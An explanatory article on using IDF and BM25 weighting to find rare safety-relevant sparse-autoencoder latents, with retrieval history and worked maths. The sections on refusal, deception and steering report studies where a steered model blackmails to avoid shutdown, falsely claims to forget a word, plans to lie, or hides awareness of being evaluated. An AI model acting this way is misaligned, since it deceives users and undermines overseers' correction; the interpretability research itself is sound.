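# Rarity weighting (IDF and BM25) for finding rare safety-relevant features in language models

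## Internal features and the search for rare behaviours

Rarity weighting comes from document retrieval. A search engine given the query "the axolotl" weights "axolotl" far more heavily than "the", because few documents contain "axolotl" and nearly all contain "the". The standard formulas are inverse document frequency (IDF), a weight that grows as fewer documents contain a term, and BM25, a retrieval score that builds on IDF. Language models have internal features that activate on some texts and not others, much as a word appears in only some documents. The same formulas can therefore be applied to these features, and might help find the few related to uncommon behaviour, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user.

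### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers often read them from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Activations contain what the model has computed about the text so far, including things that never appear in its answer, but the numbers are unlabelled.

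The obvious unit to study is the neuron, a computing unit within a layer that outputs a single number. Early researchers kept finding "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to unrelated things. A well-known example from an image model fired on cats' faces as well as on the front ends of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network that represents more properties than it has neurons gives each property a direction in the space of activations (a particular mix of many neurons) and lets the directions overlap a little. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls how hard neurons seemed to interpret in 2023. The median neuron in one small language model scored 0 out of 14 on a readability rubric, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

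Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence. Based on preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, but acknowledges that the figure depends on how much weak firing is counted. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more formal test on a related model, in which a judge model given a short written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier. It would be much harder to tell a neuron for lying from a neuron for stories about liars. Even if neurons are readable, search would still be necessary because a large model can have more than a million of them.

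### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. It has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and, on each token, an activation value $f_i$, which is zero most of the time. The encoder computes these values from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

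Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its value, plus a learned constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over many tokens,

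$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Other SAEs keep the code sparse in different ways. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest values on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every value below a learned threshold (*LangFIR*, 2026).

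In a toy example, the activation has only two numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (3, -1)$, and the dictionary has four latents with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The encoder weights equal the directions, every $b_i$ is $-0.2$, and the decoder constant is zero. Before the ReLU the four values are 2.8, −1.2, −3.2 and 0.8, so the sparse code is $(2.8, 0, 0, 0.8)$. The decoder returns $2.8 \times (1,0) + 0.8 \times (0,-1) = (2.8, -0.8)$, which is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times 3.6 = 0.36$ and the total loss is 0.44. A Top-K SAE with K = 1 would keep only the 2.8 and return $(2.8, 0)$, which raises the squared error to 1.04.

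Training uses no labels for refusal, deception or any other concept. A person or another language model names each latent afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. This is one reason to distinguish latents from features. Here, a feature is a property that the model represents internally, and a latent is an entry in one SAE's dictionary, which may capture a feature well, partly or not at all. Many papers, including Templeton and colleagues', call both "features", but their results show that the two don't match one to one. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while some concepts that the model had clearly learned had no latent of their own.

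In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller dictionary, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token, to decompose models built for document search.

These counts determine how often a typical latent fires. Firing frequency is the share of tokens, or of documents, on which a latent is active. For Clavié and colleagues' dictionary, the average is 16 in 32,768, or one token in 2,048. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and the remaining 12 million or so fired, on average, on fewer than one token in 40,000. Nearly every latent is therefore rare by everyday standards, so searching for rare latents does little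 to narrow the field. Firing frequency also depends on the unit counted. A latent that fires exactly once in every 500-token document has a frequency of 0.2% by tokens and 100% by documents.

SAEs are no longer as central to interpretability research as they were in 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team long focused on decomposing models into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards work likely to help safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers now have other tools besides SAEs, including natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation directly into a readable description (Fraser-Taliente,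 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

### Choosing which latents to inspect

Suppose a developer wants to find the latents involved when its model deceives users. A person checking one latent a minute, day and night, would need about two years for the smallest Sonnet dictionary and 64 years for the largest. Automatic labelling is much faster, but someone still has to decide which labels to trust and which latents to test, and testing takes time and computing power.

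The rarity of the behaviour makes the choice harder. If it occurs in one output in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 outputs contains about ten instances. Each of those ten texts activates many latents, most of them unrelated to the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues had this problem even with prompts written for the purpose, because the latents that fired most strongly were often related to syntax, punctuation or particular words. They therefore used several prompts on the same subject, kept the latents active on all of them, and discarded those also active on "negative" prompts about other subjects. With images, they found a set of latents that fired strongly on many pictures regardless of content. After they removed the latents that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the top latent for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

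IDF has a similar but graded effect, giving a feature less weight the more texts it fires on. It counts those texts across a whole collection, whereas Templeton and colleagues used a handful of negative prompts.

### Detecting, explaining and changing

A search can serve different aims, and what counts as a good find depends on the aim.

A developer who wants to detect a behaviour needs a latent that fires when the behaviour occurs and does not fire otherwise. For rare behaviours, the second requirement is harder to meet. If a behaviour occurs in one output in 10,000, a latent that fires on every instance of it and on only 1% of all other outputs will still produce about a hundred false positives for each true positive.

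Explaining an output means finding the latents that contributed to it, and these need not resemble the behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine, the model's answer began "I cannot". The latent that contributed most to the word "cannot", by a gradient-based estimate, was a general one for harm, active on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. This latent helps explain the refusal, but it would presumably be a poor refusal detector, since it should also fire on a crime report when the model isn't refusing anything.

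Changing a behaviour requires a latent that affects the output when someone ablates it (removes its contribution) or steers with it (adds to its contribution). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both fire when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" and that look alike by the usual evidence, which is the texts that activate them most strongly and the words they promote. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect on this answer because it was part of the mechanism for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

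The same update describes a case closer to safety, in which researchers tested several latents that all seemed to be about desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant about to be shut down has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, normally refuses. Steering with one of the latents made it blackmail, and steering with the others had no effect. Judging by the later latents each one feeds into, the ineffective candidates concerned only the discussion of desperation. They might work well for flagging texts about desperate people but would be useless for changing what the model does. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. In a small test on ten groups of look-alike latents, another Claude model tried to guess from the top activating texts which latent would steer the output. It scored 0.457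 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and improved only to 0.355 when given every kind of evidence, including the connections to later latents.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found the split between detection and intervention on a larger scale. They chose a concept in advance, such as gender, collected sentences in which one word could take either form ("she" or "he"), and built a single direction from the contrast. Some directions came from activation values, others from gradients, which measure how the model's prediction error would change if its activations or weights shifted slightly. Across 15 tasks and ten open-weight models, activation values gave the best detection and gradients the best intervention. Ready-made SAE latents, used as the reference, showed the same tension. Picking latents by their activity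 just before the word in question, rather than at the word itself, made detection worse and intervention better for most models, though intervention was still far below the gradient methods.

The tasks involved properties such as grammatical number and the country a city belongs to, so the result may not transfer to rare misconduct. If it does, IDF and BM25 will probably help with detection but be little use for choosing which latents to steer, because they use only activation values and have no information about how a latent affects the output.

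### Refusal and deception as targets

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) names refusal and deception among the safety questions to which researchers have applied SAEs. They are the usual examples because refusing is much of what safety training teaches a model to do with harmful requests, and deception would undermine any check that relies on the model's own words. However, the two have little in common as search targets.

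Refusals are usually easy to detect, because a model that declines writes something like "I can't help with that". A simple text match labels most cases correctly, though it misses half-hearted refusals. Refusals are uncommon in ordinary use but common on harmful prompts, so researchers can produce thousands of them at will. The mechanism is also fairly simple, at least in the chat models that researchers have examined. *From Correlation to Cause* summarises earlier work in which suppressing a single linear direction in the activations was enough to remove the behaviour. Researchers can therefore use refusal to check any new search method against a known answer.

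Deception has no typical wording. "The meeting is on Tuesday" may be true, a mistake or a lie. If it is false, whether it is a mistake or a lie depends on what the model represents as true when it writes the sentence. Labelling the sentence therefore requires both the facts and the model's internal representation of them, and the text may give no sign of the latter. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

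In one case study, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, although its architecture makes forgetting the word impossible. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The latent is therefore useful for changing this behaviour, but it would make a bad lie detector because the texts that activate it most strongly describe people torn over all sorts of choices, including one about an arbitration clause. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the original claim was a lie, because the model may have had no accurate representation of its own memory to contradict.

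Text about deception is also far more common than recorded acts of deception by a model. Sonnet's latent for "biding time" fires on lines from revenge dramas, and its latent for treacherous turns fires on complaints about websites that add advertising once they have won their users. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A latent's activity on a given text does not show which of these is happening. Such latents can still affect behaviour, though. When the team artificially increased the activity of a latent for secrecy, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

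To find latents related to refusal, a searcher can compare each latent's activity on refusals with its activity on other text. This is harder for deception, where labelled examples are few and doubtful. Rarity weighting would be most useful there because it needs only counts over unlabelled text, provided that rarity is related to the behaviour.

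## Inverse document frequency and its assumptions

Early research on document search used small collections in which each document had a list of keywords. A search ranked documents by how many words they shared with the user's request, so a match on a common word counted as much as a match on a rare one. *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) proposed giving rare words more weight, because a word found in few documents distinguishes between documents better than a word found in many.

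### The original weight

Librarians called an index term specific if it had a precise meaning, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage". Spärck Jones redefined a term as specific if few documents in the collection contain it, whatever it means. In a collection of 200 documents from the Cranfield project, for instance, "flow" occurred in 144, so it did little to narrow a search, though it might narrow one a lot in a collection where few documents contain it.

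Deleting very common words from requests, the simplest remedy, made results worse when Spärck Jones tried it on three collections, because users phrase their requests in common words. For example, "flow" appeared in 12 of the 42 Cranfield requests. Deleting such words lowered the highest recall (the share of relevant documents found) that a search could reach by at least 30%, and in one collection from 75% to 25%. Common words therefore had to keep some weight. In *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons*, Spärck Jones (2004) recalled that the mathematician Roger Needham suggested a suitable formula and that it had no specific theory behind it.

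The usual modern version is

$$\mathrm{idf}(t) = \log\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n$ is the document frequency, the number that contain the term $t$. The base of the logarithm only rescales all the weights together, and the examples here use base 2. In the Cranfield collection, "flow" gets $\log_2(200/144) = 0.47$. "Layer", in 62 documents, gets 1.69, and a word in only 3 documents gets 6.06. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the request words it contains, so a document with just the rare word outranks one with both "flow" and "layer", which scores 2.16.

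Spärck Jones's original formula rounded the weights to whole numbers, here 1, 3 and 7. The weighting improved results on all three collections by as much as any other method tried on them, including carefully built thesauri. The largest collection had only 797 documents, but the weighting later worked well on much larger ones.

### Deriving IDF from relevance

A theoretical basis came from a related problem. Suppose that someone has already judged which documents are relevant to a request. Robertson and Spärck Jones (1976), in *Relevance weighting of search terms*, worked out how much weight each request word should then get. Their formula uses four counts:

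- $N$, the number of documents in the collection
- $n$, the number of documents that contain the term
- $R$, the number of relevant documents
- $r$, the number of relevant documents that contain the term

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the derivation step by step. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a relevant document contains term $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that an irrelevant one does. The aim is to rank documents by their probability of relevance. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a document is relevant are proportional to the probability of seeing its words in a relevant document, divided by the probability of seeing them in an irrelevant one. If terms occur independently within each group, this ratio is a product with one factor for each query term:

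$$\prod_{\text{present}} \frac{p_i}{q_i} \prod_{\text{absent}} \frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i} \;=\; \prod_{\text{present}} \frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{q_i(1-p_i)} \prod_{\text{all}} \frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$$

The last product covers every query term, present or absent, so it is the same for all documents and has no effect on their order. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Each query term found in the document therefore adds

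$$w = \log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$$

The obvious estimates are $p \approx r/R$ and $q \approx (n-r)/(N-R)$. Substituting them, and adding 0.5 to each count, gives the relevance weight:

$$w = \log\frac{r+0.5}{R-r+0.5} - \log\frac{n-r+0.5}{N-R-n+r+0.5}$$

The left-hand fraction is the odds that a relevant document contains the term, and the right-hand fraction is the same odds for an irrelevant document. In a collection of 1,000 documents, ten of them relevant, two words that each occur in 50 documents have the same IDF, 4.3. If one word occurs in eight of the relevant documents and the other in none, their relevance weights are 6.2 and −0.2.

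The added 0.5 prevents the infinite weights that would otherwise arise whenever a term occurred in all the relevant documents. But as Robertson (1981) pointed out in *Term Frequency and Term Value*, it can also give a term a high weight without any evidence for it. In the same collection of 1,000 documents, a term that occurs in none of them gets a weight of $\log_2(990.5/10.5) = 6.6$, which is higher than the weight of the word found in eight of the ten relevant documents. Applied to the largest Sonnet dictionary, the formula would give a high weight to every latent that never fired.

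### Doing without relevance labels

Most searches start with no relevance judgements, so $R$ and $r$ are unknown. Croft and Harper (1979), in *Using Probabilistic Models of Document Retrieval Without Relevance Information*, filled the gap with two assumptions. Nearly all documents are irrelevant to any given request, so the share of the whole collection that contains the term, $n/N$, is a good estimate of $q$. There is no comparable way to estimate $p$, so they gave it the same value for every query term. The weight becomes

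$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{N-n}{n}$$

With $p = 0.5$ the constant disappears. Setting $R = r = 0$ in the relevance weight gives nearly the same weight, $\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$. Clavié and colleagues apply this version to SAE latents. In tests on 1,400 Cranfield documents, Croft and Harper's strategy gave better results than conventional searches.

Both formulas can go negative. A term that appears in more than half the documents lowers the score of any document that contains it, even though the user searched for it. Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, attributes the problem to holding $p$ constant and describes how he and Walker solved it in 1997 by letting $p$ rise with $n$, which gives $\log(N/n)$ plus a constant. Lee (2007), in *IDF Revisited*, found a simpler solution. Lee reasoned that a query term should be somewhat more common in relevant documents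 than in the whole collection, and set $p = (n+L)/(N+L)$, where $L$ is a positive constant. This gives $\log(1 + L/n)$, and setting $L = N$ gives $\log(1 + N/n)$, another common version of IDF.

The versions hardly differ for rare words, but they disagree about common ones, as the Cranfield counts show:

| Weight (base 2) | "flow", in 144 of 200 | "layer", in 62 | a word in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original whole-number weight | 1 | 3 | 7 |
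| $\log(N/n)$ | 0.47 | 1.69 | 6.06 |
| $\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$ | −1.35 | 1.15 | 5.82 |
| $\log(1+N/n)$ | 1.26 | 2.08 | 6.08 |

At their usual settings, all these derivations assume that a query term occurs in at least half of the relevant documents. This can be impossible for a very rare term. If ten documents are relevant, a word found in only three documents cannot occur in five of the relevant ones. In a rival model by Salton, Yu and Lam, which Robertson discussed in 1981, the average term's value peaks when the number of documents containing the term ($n$) equals the number of relevant documents ($R$), and falls on either side. Similarly, a latent that fires on far fewer texts than the number that show a behaviour will miss most instances of it, however high its IDF.

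### The assumptions

IDF is therefore a relevance weight for someone who has no relevance labels, and it depends on five assumptions.

1. Terms occur independently of one another, both among relevant documents and among irrelevant ones. This is what justifies adding up the weights. Set phrases violate it. In the Cranfield collection, 50 documents have all three of "boundary", "layer" and "flow", whereas about 16 would if the words were spread independently over the whole collection. The model can accommodate part of this excess, because it requires independence only within each group.
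2. Presence or absence is enough. A document that mentions a word once gets the same credit as one that mentions it fifty times. BM25 drops this assumption and adds a correction for document length.
3. Nearly all documents are irrelevant. This makes it possible to estimate $q$ from unlabelled text. It is safe for most searches, but would fail in a collection of harmful prompts and their answers, where refusals are common.
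4. Every query term is equally likely to occur in a relevant document. This replaces $p$ with a constant, so that a term's rarity alone determines its weight. The 1997 correction and Lee's version relax it by letting $p$ depend on $n$, but they still give the same weight to any two terms with the same document frequency.
5. The query has already picked the terms. All other words get a weight of zero, however rare they are.

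Violations of the independence assumption seem to do little harm. Robertson and Zaragoza note that models of this type, known as naive Bayes, work well in many fields despite large violations. They also cite Cooper's proof that it is enough for terms to be associated with each other to the same degree in relevant and irrelevant documents, which is a weaker condition than independence.

The assumption of equal likelihood is harder to defend. Lee objects that a very common word will be common in almost any subset of the collection, including the relevant documents. Conversely, a query word may be rare only because most writers prefer a synonym, and then it will be rare in the relevant documents too. Lee cites Greiff's finding that $p$ rises with $n$ in real collections.

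Robertson's 1981 paper tested whether rarer query terms have higher relevance weights, using 650 query terms from a collection at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and an estimation method designed not to build in a link with frequency. If $p$ were constant, the weights would fall as document frequency rose, but Robertson found little or no relationship. A few very common terms did have weights near zero, but most were words that the search should have ignored anyway. Even so, retrieval tests on this and other collections consistently showed that giving common terms less weight improved the results. Robertson called this a puzzle and suggested that interactions between terms, which the model leaves out, might explain it. IDF's success in ranking documents is therefore weak evidence that rarity identifies relevant terms, which is the assumption a search for latents would depend on.

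### The query comes first

IDF assumes that the words in a query are related to what the searcher wants. This assumption is the easiest to overlook because it is nearly always true in document search. Someone looking for papers on the axolotl types "axolotl", and IDF only determines how much that word counts relative to the others in the query. Robertson and Zaragoza explain that query terms are generally more common in relevant documents, but that there is no reason to expect this of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the model gives words outside the query no weight. Without this restriction, documents full of rare strings such as misspellings and serial numbers would score highly on every search.

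Search systems sometimes add terms to a query, but they use a different formula to choose them. In *On Term Selection for Query Expansion*, Robertson (1990) argued that selecting terms and weighting them are separate problems. A very rare term may be excellent evidence when it occurs, but adding it hardly changes the results because so few documents contain it. Robertson and Zaragoza therefore rank candidates by an "offer weight", the relevance weight multiplied by $r$.

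In the collection of 1,000 documents with ten relevant ones, a word that occurs in a single document, which is relevant, has a relevance weight and an offer weight of 8.3. The earlier word, found in 50 documents including eight of the relevant ones, has a lower relevance weight, 6.2, but a higher offer weight, 50. IDF alone would rank the one-off word higher, by 10.0 to 4.3. Calculating an offer weight, however, requires relevance labels to determine $r$.

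IDF can therefore only weight terms that someone has already chosen. This assumption still holds when Clavié and colleagues search documents by their latents, because the user's query activates certain latents and IDF weights those. A developer looking for deception latents has no such query, because finding the right latents is the task. Ranking the whole dictionary by IDF would put the latents that fired on a single document at the top, whatever they were about. The developer needs another way to pick candidates, such as a set of texts that show the behaviour.

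### IDF as information

Many writers have tried to justify IDF without using relevance, most often through information theory. A random document contains the term with probability $P \approx n/N$, so $\log(N/n)$ is approximately $-\log P$. In discussions of Shannon's theory of communication, people often treat $-\log P$ as the amount of information in an event of probability $P$. On this reading, learning that a document contains a word found in 3 of 200 documents provides 6.06 bits, and rare words deserve more weight because they are more informative.

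Robertson had suggested something similar in 1974, but his 2004 paper rejects it on several grounds. Shannon's measure, entropy, applies to a set of possible messages of which exactly one arrives, so their probabilities add up to one:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

A document contains many words, so the shares of documents containing each word do not add up to one. Treating each word position as a separate message would avoid this, but the probabilities would then apply to positions in a text, and the number of documents that contain a word is hard to derive from those.

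The information reading also gives no reason to ignore words outside the query. If rarity made a word informative, every rare word in a document would be informative, whatever the query. In the relevance model, leaving these words out follows from an explicit assumption.

Robertson's remaining objection is that he knows of no theorem that gives individual values of $-\log P$ a practical meaning, as Shannon's theorem does for entropy. Suppose that a source sends one of two messages, with probabilities 0.89 and 0.11. The values of $-\log P$ for the two messages are 0.17 and 3.18 bits, and the entropy is about half a bit per message. Shannon proved that a long sequence of such messages can be compressed to about half its length, but Robertson knows of no comparable result for the two individual values.

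Some of the alternatives are the relevance model in another form. Papineni (2001) used a document as a query and found that IDF weights were the best term weights for retrieving that same document. Robertson points out that this is a special case of the relevance model in which only one document is relevant and it is certain to contain every query term.

Robertson concludes that the relevance model explains IDF well. It is the best of these accounts for document search because it explains why the query matters. However, it predicts a link between rarity and relevance weight that his own 1981 data did not show.

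*A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque, 2025) gives a more recent account, based on statistics. It compares TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's IDF by the number of times the term occurs in a document, with a standard significance test for whether a term is concentrated in one document by more than chance. The negative logarithm of the test's p-value is closely related to a variant of TF-IDF that replaces IDF with inverse collection frequency, the logarithm of total words in the collection divided by total occurrences of the term. The link extends to ordinary TF-IDF only under the idealised conditions that all documents have the same length and every document that contains the term contains it equally often. This account needs no query, but it explains something different, namely why a term stands out in a particular document.

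### IDF as deviation from chance

Inverse collection frequency depends on how often a word occurs, while IDF depends on how many documents it occurs in. The two are usually close. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, counted 193 words in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989 and found a correlation of −0.994 between IDF and the logarithm of word frequency. Yet attempts to replace IDF with word frequency had not been very successful. Church and Gale argued that the small difference between the two measures is what makes a good keyword.

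In one collection of stories, "boycott" and "somewhat" occurred almost equally often, 1,009 and 1,013 times, but "boycott" appeared in only 676 stories while "somewhat" appeared in 979. A story containing "boycott" is probably about a boycott, whereas a story containing "somewhat" could be about anything.

To see how much bunching to expect by chance, suppose that a word's $f$ occurrences fall at random over $D$ documents. The number in any one document then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $f/D$. The probability that a document has none is $e^{-f/D}$, so the expected number of documents with at least one is

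$$D\left(1 - e^{-f/D}\right)$$

This gives 1,003 documents for "boycott" and 1,007 for "somewhat". Residual IDF is the observed IDF minus the IDF that these expected counts would produce:

| | Occurrences | Documents | Expected documents | IDF | Expected IDF | Residual IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boycott" | 1,009 | 676 | 1,003 | 6.98 | 6.41 | 0.57 |
| "somewhat" | 1,013 | 979 | 1,007 | 6.45 | 6.41 | 0.04 |

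The ordinary IDF of "boycott" is only 8% higher than that of "somewhat", but its residual IDF is about 14 times as high. Church and Gale found the same pattern in a set of 53 words that each occurred between 1,000 and 1,020 times. "Governors", "festival" and "gang" were the most concentrated, while words such as "heading" and "noting" were distributed close to chance. They attribute this pattern to hidden properties of documents, such as topic, author or genre, that affect the use of good keywords. For example, "boycott" is likely to occur several times in a story about a boycott.

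A word that occurs only once in the collection has the highest possible IDF, here 16.4, but its residual IDF is almost zero because a single occurrence can only fall in one document. The largest deviations were among words of medium frequency, and Church and Gale conjectured that the best keywords are found there. They noted that this goes against the standard practice of favouring extremely rare words regardless of how they are distributed.

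The weights also depend on when the documents were collected. For the 53 words, IDF in 1989 had a correlation of 0.80 with IDF in 1988 but only 0.48 with IDF in 1992. This is a reason to count how often latents fire on a background corpus (the texts used to compute document frequency) that resembles the outputs under study.

Residual IDF looks better suited than plain IDF to selecting latents without a query, because it needs only two counts per latent and does not favor latents just for being rare. It can show that a latent's activity depends on some property of the text, but not which property. For example, one of the 53 words was "lying", which occurred in 853 stories and so has a residual IDF of about 0.23, between "somewhat" and "boycott". The word can refer to a witness deceiving a court or to a body on the floor, and the counts do not separate the two meanings.

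## BM25 and its assumptions

BM25 extends IDF by accounting for how often a term occurs in a document and how long the document is. A team at City University in London developed it in the early 1990s for a search system called Okapi ("BM" stands for "best match"). It is still widely used. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues note in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (2020) that many search systems use it to fetch candidate documents, which a neural network then ranks.

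### Counts as evidence of topic

Church and Gale found that a single Poisson distribution does not fit the spread of good keywords, such as "boycott", across documents. The two-Poisson model, which Harter proposed in 1975, uses two such distributions. It assumes that each document either is or is not about the concept a term stands for, a hidden property called eliteness. The count of "boycott" follows a Poisson distribution with a high mean, $\lambda$, in documents about boycotts and one with a low mean, $\mu$, in all others. The count is therefore noisy evidence of the topic. A story that uses the word four times is almost certainly about a boycott, while a story that uses it once may only mention one in passing.

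The model also assumes that the count is related to relevance only through the topic. Let $p'$ be the probability that a relevant document is about the term's concept, and $q'$ the same probability for an irrelevant document. The reasoning behind the relevance weight then gives a term that occurs $tf$ times the weight

$$w(tf) = \log\frac{\left(p'\lambda^{tf}e^{-\lambda} + (1-p')\mu^{tf}e^{-\mu}\right)\left(q'e^{-\lambda} + (1-q')e^{-\mu}\right)}{\left(q'\lambda^{tf}e^{-\lambda} + (1-q')\mu^{tf}e^{-\mu}\right)\left(p'e^{-\lambda} + (1-p')e^{-\mu}\right)}$$

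The left-hand brackets compare how likely this count is in relevant and irrelevant documents. The right-hand brackets make the same comparison for a count of zero, so that a document without the term gets a weight of zero.

This formula has four unknowns for every term, and nobody can directly observe which documents are about which topics. An earlier attempt to estimate the two means from the counts had helped little. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, therefore looked for a simpler formula with the same general shape. The weight rises with each further occurrence but saturates, or levels off, at a maximum that is roughly the relevance weight the term would have if its topic were observable. However often a story repeats "boycott", the repetition can at most show that the story is about a boycott,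 which is only partial evidence that it is relevant.

Their replacement was

$$w(tf) \approx \frac{tf}{k_1 + tf} \times w$$

where $w$ is the ordinary relevance weight, which becomes IDF when there are no relevance labels, and $k_1$ is a constant that controls how quickly the curve flattens. A small $k_1$ makes the first occurrence count for nearly everything, and a large one makes the curve almost straight.

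To see how close the approximation is, suppose that half of the relevant documents and 1% of the irrelevant ones are about boycotts, and that the word occurs on average three times in documents about boycotts and 0.1 times in others. The approximation uses $k_1 = 1.2$ and has the same maximum as the exact weight, 6.55.

| Occurrences of "boycott" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact two-Poisson weight (base 2) | 1.31 | 5.00 | 6.46 | 6.55 | 6.55 |
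| Approximation | 2.98 | 4.10 | 4.68 | 5.04 | 5.85 |

The exact weight follows an S-shaped curve. A single mention is weak evidence, because nearly one in ten documents that are not about boycotts also mentions the word, but a second mention is strong evidence. The approximation instead rises most steeply at the first mention, whatever the term. Robertson and Walker knew about this difference and suggested raising the counts to a power to restore the S-shape. The City team tried a version of this later that year, but it did not help.

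The weight never levels off in the special case where every relevant document is about the term's concept and no irrelevant document is. The formula then reduces to $tf \times \log(\lambda/\mu)$, so each occurrence adds the same amount. Robertson and Zaragoza point out that this matches TF-IDF, and that TF-IDF therefore fits a search where a single term determines whether a document is relevant. But they report that the saturating version has usually worked better.

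### Document length

The two-Poisson model makes little sense unless all documents are the same length, because a word has more chances to occur in a long document. Weights that ignore length can do badly, as the City team found with its first entry to TREC, a US-run series of conferences that compares search systems on shared collections. It scored documents only by the presence or absence of terms, and the software had truncated a few hundred of the longest documents. When the team reran it on the full texts, the share of relevant documents among the top five results fell from 50% to 37%, apparently because the scoring favoured long documents, few of which were relevant.

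Whether to correct term counts for document length depends on why a document is long. Robertson and Walker considered two explanations. Under the verbosity hypothesis, the author used more words to say the same thing, so a search engine should divide the counts by the length. Under the scope hypothesis, the author covered more ground, in the extreme case by joining several unrelated documents together, so the counts need no correction. Real collections contain both kinds of document, and Robertson and Walker noticed that some long news items in TREC read like strings of short ones.

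Robertson, Walker and colleagues tested two extremes, no correction for document length (BM15) and full correction (BM11). In *Okapi at TREC-3* (1994), they combined these into a single formula, BM25, with an adjustable setting for the amount of correction.

### The full formula

In its usual modern form, a document's BM25 score is

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{idf}(t) \times \frac{(k_1+1)\,tf}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf}$$

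The sum covers the terms in the query. The other symbols are:

- $tf$, the number of times the term occurs in the document
- $dl$, the length of the document
- $avdl$, the average length of the documents in the collection
- $k_1$, which controls saturation
- $b$, between 0 and 1, which controls how far the score corrects for length

Document length can be in any sensible unit, such as words or characters, because BM25 uses only the ratio to the average length. The factor $k_1+1$ in the numerator multiplies every score equally, so it does not change the ranking. With this factor, a term that occurs once in a document of average length scores exactly its IDF. The original version had one more constant for terms repeated in the query and another for a further length correction, but later users mostly dropped them.

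Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity*, part of the documentation for a widely used search library, gives default values of $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$. At these settings the fraction in the formula, which multiplies the IDF, takes these values:

| Occurrences | Document of average length | Document twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Upper limit | 2.2 | 2.2 |

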